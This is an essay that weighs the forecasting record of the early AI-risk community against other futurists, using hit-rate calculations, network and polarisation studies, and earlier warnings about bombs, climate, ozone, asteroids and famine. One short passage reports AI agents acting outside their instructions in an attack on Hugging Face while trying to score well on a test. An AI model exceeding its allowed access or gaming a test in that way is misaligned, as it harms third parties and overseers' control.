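Most people who predict distant technology get a lot wrong, so the community's record is informative only when compared with theirs. Before he worked on AI risk full time, Holden Karnofsky looked for systematic studies of such predictions, found few that he could interpret, and commissioned one from a small firm, Arb Research, on Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, not because their predictions came true. The researchers searched 475 files covering about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and rated each prediction for difficulty as well as accuracy.

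About half of Asimov's difficult long-range predictions were right, and Karnofsky found them impressive. Clarke was right about as often, but his predictions were less impressive. Heinlein was right about 35% of the time, and some of his successes were predictions like nobody inventing time travel. Karnofsky concluded that the overall record looked "fine". He thought modern forecasts about AI should do better, because their authors put in much more work. He also had a stake in the answer, since he was arguing that this could be humanity's most important century and his employer was funding work on that basis.

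Luu reached a much gloomier conclusion. He took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and everyone on it whom he could score did badly. Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the trend-watcher Patrick Dixon 10%. The people who did well mostly had deep knowledge of their own industries and learned from their mistakes. They included the programmer Steve Yegge, at 50%, and Microsoft's early leaders, whose predictions were too loosely dated to score exactly. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% by betting against other people's rash predictions. Luu picked these successful forecasters from memory, which he says could bias the comparison.

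Much of the disagreement comes from how people score predictions. An admirer credited Kurzweil with 115 correct predictions out of 147 and another 12 that were "essentially correct", or 86% in total. Luu checked a list that the admirer had cited and got 7%. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), which used volunteer assessors, found that more than half of his predictions for 2019 were strongly wrong, while an earlier check of his predictions for 2009 had found about as many right as wrong. Open Philanthropy describes a similar problem with a famous 1967 set of forecasts for the year 2000, where expert panellists differed greatly on how many had come true.

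*Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post, may explain some of these results. Based on a reading of many old predictions, it suggests that futurists were much better than educated opinion at judging what would be technically possible, but tended to expect it too soon and were as bad as everyone else at foreseeing its long-term effects on society. These are one reader's impressions, and the post calls for a proper study. But they fit the extropians and Yudkowsky, who were right that very capable AI was possible when most educated people doubted it, and wrong about when it would come and how people would build it. The claim that AI could end humanity is about consequences, where the post suggests futurists have shown the least skill.

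Luu also found that bad forecasters applied a few big ideas to every subject without knowing much about any of them, and the extropians often did this with nanotechnology and exponential growth. Some members of the community did acquire deep knowledge of AI. Yudkowsky had thought about its dangers for longer than almost anyone, but his theory of how to build it was wrong. In 2011 Shane Legg, who knew the technology as an insider, gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, an estimate that seemed eccentric at the time but now looks much more reasonable.

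### What events have borne out by December 2026

The claim that AI would become powerful within a few decades has held up very well. Most specialists, including Geoffrey Hinton, didn't expect anything like the present systems so soon. The community was right to treat a technology that barely existed as one of the most important subjects in the world.

Events have also supported the narrower claim that capable systems would act outside their makers' instructions. OpenAI's agents did this in the July attack on Hugging Face. Unlike the "AI" in Yudkowsky's AI-box games, they didn't need to persuade anyone to let them out. Companies had already connected many of their models to the internet so that customers could use them. The general worry was right, but people were less careful than the games assumed.

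The existential part of the claim, that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, remains untested. The agents in July were trying to do well on a test, and nobody has shown that they had a lasting plan to gain power. No single project has suddenly overtaken the rest of the world. Instead, several companies have used huge amounts of computing power to develop similar systems at about the same time, which looks more like what Hanson and More expected. Companies now use AI to speed up AI research, but published measurements of how much it helps differ.

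A forecast of human extinction can turn out wrong if a deadline passes, or remain unresolved, but nobody would be left to record it as correct. Judging such a forecast therefore depends mostly on partial evidence, and people disagree about how closely a machine that cheats on a test resembles one that would take over the world.

### An illustrative hit rate

The following illustrative calculation shows how much the result depends on which claims we count. Suppose that before looking at the record, we expect 10% of a group's unusual claims to be right, which is the top of the range Luu found among well-known futurists. We can express this as a Beta(1,9) distribution, which is roughly like having already seen one success and nine failures. A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution describes our uncertainty about a success rate, and its average is *a* / (*a* + *b*). Each hit adds one to *a* and each miss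 adds one to *b*.

Of eight claims from the record, two were right: that AI would soon become powerful and that COVID-19 was a serious danger. The six misses are a nanotechnology catastrophe, the Singularity Institute building its own AI by about 2010, a basement team building AI with little computing power, and three of Drexler's forecasts for 2026 (assemblers, revived cryonics patients and uploaded minds). This gives a Beta(3,15) distribution with a mean of 3/18, or about 17%, though a rate from 5% to 33% would also be quite compatible with it.

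| Which claims count | Hits | Misses | Estimated hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight claims above | 2 | 6 | 3/18, about 17% |
| Leave out COVID-19, because epidemiologists gave the same warning | 1 | 6 | 2/17, about 12% |
| Add agents acting outside their instructions as a separate hit | 3 | 6 | 4/19, about 21% |
| Treat the four misses linked to nanotechnology as one | 2 | 3 | 3/15, or 20% |
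| Leave out Yudkowsky's claims from before 2002 | 2 | 4 | 3/16, about 19% |
| Use the six technologies in the extropians' FAQ, with AI as the only hit | 1 | 5 | 2/16, or 12.5% |
| Make the most favourable of these choices together | 3 | 2 | 4/15, about 27% |

The four misses linked to nanotechnology are the war, the assemblers, the revived patients and the uploaded minds, since people who expected the last two usually expected tiny machines to do the reviving and uploading. Counting them as one miss is reasonable because the mistakes weren't independent. But then a critic can ask why AI progress and misbehaving agents should count as two successes. The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Someone who began with no opinion, represented by a Beta(1,1) prior, would get 30% from the same eight claims.

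Luck is still a possible explanation. If each of the eight claims had an independent 10% chance of being right, the chance of two or more successes would be about 19%. The count also gives every claim the same weight, though the community spent far more time and money on AI than on cryonics, and the AI claim matters more than the other seven together. A group that is right one time in six can be well worth listening to if checking its claims takes little effort and the successful one is very important, but nobody should accept its confident predictions without checking them.

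### Having ideas and judging probabilities

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that Garfinkel's method of listing mistakes was unfair to original thinkers. He argued that most people never made big claims, often because they couldn't have thought of the early arguments themselves, and so have clean records. He wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone breaking new ground. He also thought hindsight makes it hard to see how many foolish things other people would have said in Yudkowsky's place. Another commenter argued that from about 2004 to 2014 nobody was a better guide to AI and its risks than Yudkowsky, though he later put Bostrom slightly ahead.

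Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but said that whether to give his probabilities unusual weight is a separate question. A person may be the first to see that something could happen and still be bad at estimating how likely it is. Garfinkel thought that the community had already settled whether to take AI risk seriously, so the probability now mattered more.

Shah gave an example of why the probability of AI killing everyone matters. Suppose a funder is considering a project to prevent a pandemic from wiping out humanity. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, the project only matters in one future out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, the project matters in half of them, so it is 5,000 times as valuable. Ngo answered that funders shouldn't copy anyone's probabilities. They should first reduce Yudkowsky's confidence, then give his general outlook some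 share of their attention and money. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of an idea and Ngo is 10% sure. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, give it 30% of the weight and keep 70% for his own view. This comes to 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. That doubles Ngo's estimate, which is a large change but much less than Yudkowsky would want.

Ngo and Garfinkel are both partly right, because they're talking about different uses of a track record. For someone looking for neglected ideas, the community's misses do little harm, since they can discard a bad idea after examining it. For someone dividing a budget between pandemics and AI, Yudkowsky's overconfidence could be very expensive. The makeup explanation is mainly about noticing ideas, so Ngo's point helps it more. But Garfinkel later added that a pioneer may be early just because he is overconfident and gets ahead of the evidence. This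 fits Yudkowsky, who was very sure about nanotechnology before he was very sure about AI.

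## Whether like-minded groups find neglected dangers

The early community's record is mixed, so it may have noticed AI risk by luck, and one group's record is too short to settle the matter. The case that its unusual makeup helped would be stronger if like-minded groups in general tended to find dangers that other people neglect. Sociologists, philosophers and psychologists have studied parts of that claim with models and experiments. Earlier warnings about nuclear bombs, carbon dioxide, ozone, asteroids and famine provide a rougher historical check.

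### How a strange idea spreads

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) defines a complex contagion as a belief or behaviour that people adopt only after contact with at least two others who already have. Hearing about it repeatedly from one friend isn't enough. One contact can spread a cold, but most people want more encouragement before they take up an idea that could cost them money or make them look foolish. A surprising story is less likely to be invented if several people tell it, and a person who joins a movement with friends is less likely to seem deviant.

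Suppose 1,000 people stand in a ring. Each knows the two nearest people on either side and adopts an idea once two of those four have. If two neighbours, Ann and Ben, adopt it, the person next to Ben knows both of them and adopts it too. The person after that knows Ben and the new adopter, so they adopt it as well. The idea spreads round the ring in both directions and reaches everyone in about 500 steps.

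Now suppose the same 1,000 people have four random contacts each, and two random people adopt the idea. It can reach a third person only if somebody knows both of them. Each of the first adopter's four contacts has about a 4 in 1,000 chance of also knowing the second adopter, so the chance of a shared contact is about 4 × 4/1,000, or 1.6%. The idea therefore nearly always stops with the first two people. Even if they share a contact, the chance of the idea then reaching a fourth person is only about 2%.

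This comparison slightly overstates the ring's advantage, because Ann and Ben started as neighbours. Two people picked at random from the ring share a contact only if they stand within four places of each other, and the chance of that is 0.8%. A close-knit network therefore helps people who already know each other, because their idea can keep spreading without a gap, but it doesn't help isolated pioneers. I. J. Good had no such neighbours when he proposed his association in 1970, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom were on the same mailing list.

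Some people may also be influenced by contacts who haven't adopted an idea. Centola and Macy point out that a well-connected manager may hear about an innovation early but adopt it late, because she also knows many people who are ignoring it. Hinton and Bengio were in a similar position in 2015. They had heard the argument for AI risk, but most of their colleagues were unworried, whereas a student on LessWrong had far fewer sceptics to impress.

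Close-knit networks keep their advantage only if people stick to the rule about two contacts. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that if some people adopt an idea with less encouragement than that, links between distant strangers speed up its spread. In data on households in rural China, adding 10% more links at random spread an idea faster than adding 25% more between people who already had a friend in common. Jaan Tallinn, who got involved after reading Yudkowsky's essays, may have needed little encouragement. A few people like him could spread a strange idea beyond a close-knit group, or without one.

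### Similar friends and a diet diary

The sociologist Damon Centola also tested these ideas on real people. *Experimenting with Buddies* (van der Leij, 2011) describes a fitness website he set up, where each member could see the activities of a set of anonymous "health buddies". In an experiment published in 2010, he arranged some members in clusters, where buddies had buddies in common, and linked others at random. The experiment involved 1,528 people, according to MIT News. More people signed up for a health forum in the clusters, as the theory predicts.

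Centola's 2011 experiment bears more directly on like-minded groups. He gave every network the same pattern of links, but matched buddies by age, sex and body mass index in half of the networks and assigned them at random in the rest. He then introduced an online diet diary through one dummy member, and people could learn about it only from their buddies. Live Science's *Healthy Habits Are Most Contagious Among Similar Friends* reports that the 710 participants were three times as likely to adopt the diary in the matched networks. According to HealthDay's *Circle of Friends Key to Adopting Healthy Habits*, more than 12% of the obese participants in the matched networks adopted it, compared with none in the random networks.

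Centola assigned people at random, so his experiment can show that similarity caused the difference, which the LessWrong surveys can't do because readers chose to join. But he matched people on physical traits and age, not outlook, and keeping a free diary is a much smaller commitment than devoting a career to an unpopular danger. Van der Leij also asks how far the result would apply to behaviour that people adopt gradually, such as time spent on something.

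If the website had offered a useless diet instead of the diary, similar buddies would presumably have spread that too. Centola and Macy give urban legends as an example of a complex contagion, because they become credible when several people repeat them.

### Whether a close-knit group gets the right answer

To find a danger, a group must both judge the evidence well and spread the word. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagines four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment that seems better, so two try the new one. The other two stay with the old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and learn nothing about the new one from doing so.

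Suppose the new treatment is better, but both trials go badly. Each trial had a 40% chance of a bad result if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. When the four researchers share their results, their estimates of the chance that the new treatment is better fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All of these are below half, so everyone goes back to the old treatment and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the new treatment is better, this happens 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher hadn't heard about her colleague's bad result, she would still have put the chance at 56% and run another trial.

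Zollman simulated small groups of researchers comparing an old treatment with a new one. Groups in which each researcher saw only two others' results found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw everything, but they took much longer. Early AI risk research resembles the new treatment in that people who never study a neglected danger get no evidence that they should have. The community's weak ties to mainstream AI may have kept it from being discouraged by a verdict like the 2009 AAAI panel's, which most AI researchers would have found persuasive.

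Inside the community, however, communication was dense, and nearly everyone read the same few writers on the same forum. Zollman modeled every possible network of six researchers and found that networks were more accurate when they had fewer links and when a researcher's contacts were less likely to know one another. But according to Centola and Macy, an idea that is hard to adopt needs contacts who know one another to spread. If both models are right, having contacts who knew one another made the community good at keeping an idea alive but worse at judging it.

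Zollman's result holds only in some conditions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran his simulations with a wider range of assumptions. Zollman had made the better treatment work 50.1% of the time and the other one 50%, which makes them extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, raising the better treatment's success rate to 51% cut the advantage of sparse communication to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% eliminated the advantage. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the sparse group was right 100% of the time and the fully connected group 99.12%, but the sparse group took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

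Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that talking less helps only when learning is hard, because there are few researchers, little data or only a small difference to detect. The first two conditions describe AI risk research in 2005 well, so their correction doesn't rule out a benefit for the early community. But groups that talk less do well in these models because somebody keeps running trials, and the results eventually show who was right. Early AI risk researchers had almost no trials that could show whether their idea was right, although isolation could keep them from dropping it too soon.

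Rosenstock and colleagues also suggest a better remedy than ignoring good data, which is to have stubborn researchers who see everyone's results but keep investigating the less popular theory. This is perhaps the best theoretical support for the value of a contrarian temperament. The remedy needs only a few such researchers, though, and they don't have to resemble one another. Rosenstock and colleagues add that the models are so simplified that nobody knows which real communities they describe.

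Other work suggests that who talks to whom matters more than how much they talk. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) analysed experiments in which people made estimates before and after communicating, and found that they were more likely to improve or stay the same than to get worse. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) modelled people who communicate mainly with others like themselves. Beliefs were most accurate when people communicated a lot with all kinds of others, but polarised and had low accuracy when they communicated a lot with similar people. This counts against the early community, whose members wrote a great deal, mostly for one another.

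### Outsiders who solve problems

There is good evidence for another part of the makeup explanation, that outsiders can see what insiders miss. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that 26 companies' laboratories had failed to solve. The companies posted the problems to a network of up to 80,000 scientists and offered prizes, and more than 12,000 scientists expressed interest. Scientists were more likely to win the further their own field was from the problem's.

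Their explanation is that specialists share the same assumptions about a problem, while an outsider may look at it in a way that makes it easy. They describe a problem in chemical engineering that a physicist solved with electromagnetism. They also cite the prize Britain offered in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that awarded it, expected the answer to come from astronomy, but John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a better clock.

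Most members of the early community were outsiders to AI, so this supports the idea that they could contribute something, but it gives much less support to the value of being alike. The companies didn't know in advance which outside field would help, so they benefited from asking thousands of people with different training. A hundred outsiders who have all read the same essays would bring much less variety. LessWrong's readers were also overwhelmingly men, whereas Jeppesen and Lakhani found that women did significantly better than men, which they attribute to women's place outside the inner circle of science.

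The companies could also recognise a right answer. They judged the entries without knowing who had sent them, and the longitude board could test a clock at sea. Jeppesen and Lakhani limit their argument to problems with clear criteria for a solution. Nobody could test a claim about superintelligence in 2005, so the community could have produced many bad ideas for every good one, with no test to rule them out.

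### What happens when people who agree talk

People who share an opinion tend to hold it more strongly after discussing it, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, gives the example of opponents of the minimum wage, who are likely to oppose it even more after talking to each other. According to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, hundreds of studies from more than a dozen countries have found the effect. It happens partly because people hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour.

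The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and his colleagues tested this in Colorado by having residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss politics with their neighbours. He reports on Oxford University Press's blog that the two cities disagreed much more afterwards and opinions within each group became much more uniform. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he adds that groups shift further if their members already lean to an extreme or share a strong identity. Both conditions applied to the early AI-risk community.

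Even so, the early community's record doesn't show its members steadily coming to agree. Hanson, More and Yudkowsky still disagree about superintelligence, and only a minority of LessWrong's readers in 2012 thought AI was the most likely catastrophe. Yudkowsky became much more certain of disaster over the following decade, as group polarisation would predict, but rapid progress in AI during those years could also explain the change.

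Polarisation also affects the people who ignored the danger. The members of the 2009 AAAI panel had similar training, and most came away unworried. Nobody measured their opinions beforehand, so we can't tell whether the meeting made them more confident. But mainstream AI researchers were a like-minded group too, and if like-mindedness helps people find neglected dangers, we would have to explain why it didn't help them find this one.

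Sunstein thinks like-minded groups can do good as well as harm. Manasclerk's *Deliberative Trouble?* (2004) quotes him calling them a possible "safeguard against social injustice and unreasonableness". People with an unpopular view may need somewhere to develop it before they can defend it to everyone else, and a like-minded group protects whatever view its members hold.

To take an invented example, suppose there are 100 strange claims about danger, of which five are true. In ordinary company, people drop nine in ten of them out of embarrassment, whether or not they are true, which leaves ten claims and on average half a true one. A like-minded group keeps 60 of the 100, so it has three true claims and 57 false ones. That is six times as many true claims as everyone else has, but a claim picked at random from the group's list still has only a 5% chance of being true. If testing then removes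 two thirds of the false claims and none of the true ones, 19 false claims remain and the chance rises to 3 in 22, or about 14%. The group keeps more true claims under consideration, but it needs outside evidence to tell them from the false ones.

### Five earlier warnings

If like-minded groups are especially good at finding dangers, we might expect to find them behind earlier warnings that turned out to be right.

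Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had trained in Berlin, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in September 1933. He had recently fled Germany and had no university post. He patented the idea and wanted to keep it secret, but the War Office saw no need, so he had to persuade the Admiralty to accept the patent in 1936. Almost nobody backed him until scientists in Berlin split the uranium atom at the end of 1938. Then he and a few other refugees, including Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, who set up a committee on uranium in October 1939.

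These refugees had similar training, several were Hungarian, and all had reason to fear a German bomb. They were also among the best physicists in the world, and colleagues could check their claims about uranium in weeks. By Szilard's account, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if it means that we may die of it. Physicists were weighing small probabilities against enormous stakes sixty years before the Singularity Institute opened.

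In 1938 Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer who studied the weather in his spare time, told the Royal Meteorological Society that burning fuel had raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air and that the world had warmed by about a quarter of a degree Celsius in fifty years. The professional meteorologists who heard him were polite and mostly unconvinced. He was right about the warming, but he welcomed it because he thought it would help farmers in the north and hold off the next ice age. In 1965 President Johnson's science advisers warned that carbon dioxide could change the climate, and in 1992 governments agreed on a climate treaty.

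Callendar had no group supporting him, and his case is the best historical argument that one would have helped, because hardly anyone followed up his work for almost twenty years. But scientists also lacked good measurements of carbon dioxide until Charles Keeling began taking them in Hawaii in 1958, and a group would have had trouble convincing anyone without those measurements.

In 1974 Sherwood Rowland, a chemistry professor at the University of California, Irvine, and Mario Molina, a chemist there who had just finished his doctorate, argued in *Nature* that the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects us from ultraviolet light. Environmental groups took up the cause and chemical companies disputed it. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the two chemists in 1976, and the United States banned most aerosol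 uses of the gases in 1978. In 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which led to a worldwide phase-out.

The danger from asteroids became a serious subject in 1980. Luis Alvarez, a Nobel-winning physicist, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel found unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal that is rare on Earth's surface, in rock from the time the dinosaurs died out. They concluded that an asteroid had hit Earth. A few planetary astronomers who were already searching for near-Earth asteroids then pressed for a systematic survey. Congress asked NASA to study the danger in 1990. In 1994 people around the world watched a comet hit Jupiter, and in 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the largest near-Earth asteroids within ten years.

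Paul Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist who specialised in butterflies. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), written with his wife Anne, he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. There were terrible famines in that decade, but far fewer people died, because farmers grew much more food with new varieties of wheat and rice. Plant breeders had been working on these varieties since the 1940s, so Ehrlich can't take much credit for averting the disaster.

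| Warning | Training and position | Group behind it | First official response | Larger response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, 1933 | Physicist, refugee without a post | None until 1939, then refugee physicists | Uranium committee, 1939 (6 years) | Manhattan Project, 1942 (9 years) |
| Callendar, 1938 | Steam engineer, amateur in meteorology | None | US science advisers' report, 1965 (27 years) | UN climate treaty, 1992 (54 years) |
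| Molina and Rowland, 1974 | University chemists | Other scientists and environmental groups | US ban on most aerosol uses, 1978 (4 years) | Montreal Protocol, 1987 (13 years) |
| Alvarez and colleagues, 1980 | Physicist, geologist and two chemists at Berkeley | A few planetary astronomers | Request from Congress, 1990 (10 years) | NASA survey, 1998 (18 years) |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | Butterfly biologist, Stanford professor | Sierra Club and Zero Population Growth | Nixon's message to Congress, 1969 (1 year) | US population commission, 1970 (2 years) |

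By the same measure, AI risk took 23 years, from the opening of the Singularity Institute in 2000 to the Bletchley Park summit. Only Callendar's warning, which had nobody to promote it, took longer.

Ehrlich's alarm resembles the AI risk movement most closely. The director of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, suggested that he write the book, and Ehrlich helped to found Zero Population Growth, whose members shared his view of the danger and recruited on campuses. His warning had the most committed movement and got the quickest response, but it was the one that failed. He wasn't the only cause of the response, because the American government was already paying for family planning abroad and many officials shared his fears. Those fears harmed people in India, where officials sterilised about eight million people in a single year, 1976–77, many of them under pressure. The roots of that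 campaign were much older than the book.

Callendar and Ehrlich strayed furthest from their own fields, and of the two only Callendar was right. The four correct warnings came mostly from trained scientists working close to their own subjects, and none began in a movement of outsiders. In three of these cases, officials seem to have been persuaded by evidence that other scientists could check, such as split uranium, ozone measurements and craters. Five cases can't establish a rule, but they give little reason to think that like-minded outsiders usually notice dangers first.

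### The warnings nobody remembers

All five of these warnings are famous, so they are a biased sample. A correct warning gets into textbooks and may win its author a Nobel Prize, as Molina and Rowland's did, but a false one is usually forgotten. People remember Ehrlich's false warning because his book sold millions of copies and made a prediction with a date.

In the invented example, the like-minded group made three true claims and 57 false ones. Suppose that fifty years later people remember all three true claims and only one of the false ones. A historian who studies the remembered warnings will conclude that the group was right three times out of four, when it was actually right one time in twenty. More success stories would make the historian more confident without adding information about the 56 forgotten claims.

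People forget insiders' false alarms too. In 1976 American health officials feared that a strain of swine flu found at an army base would cause a pandemic like that of 1918. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks, and the pandemic never came. Some warnings look false because people acted on them. If every country had stopped using ozone-destroying gases in 1975, nobody would have seen the Antarctic hole, and Molina and Rowland might now be known for exaggerating. So a list of failures would need as much care as a list of successes.

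To avoid the problem, a researcher could list everything a set of groups was warning about in, say, 1970, before looking up what happened. The researcher could then compare the like-minded groups with the mixed ones. Old newsletters and conference programmes would make this possible, though the most obscure groups left few records.

Most studies start from the outcome. In *Warnings* (2017), the former White House security officials Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy examined people who had correctly predicted disasters, including Hurricane Katrina and the collapse of Bernard Madoff's fraud. They listed traits these people shared, such as technical expertise, reliance on data and a readiness to question what everyone else believed. They then considered people whose warnings were still unresolved, including Yudkowsky. But to judge whether these traits predict accuracy, they would need to know how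 many people with the same traits had been wrong. Paul Ehrlich, for example, had a doctorate, a post at Stanford, plenty of statistics and little respect for received opinion when he wrongly predicted mass famine in 1968.
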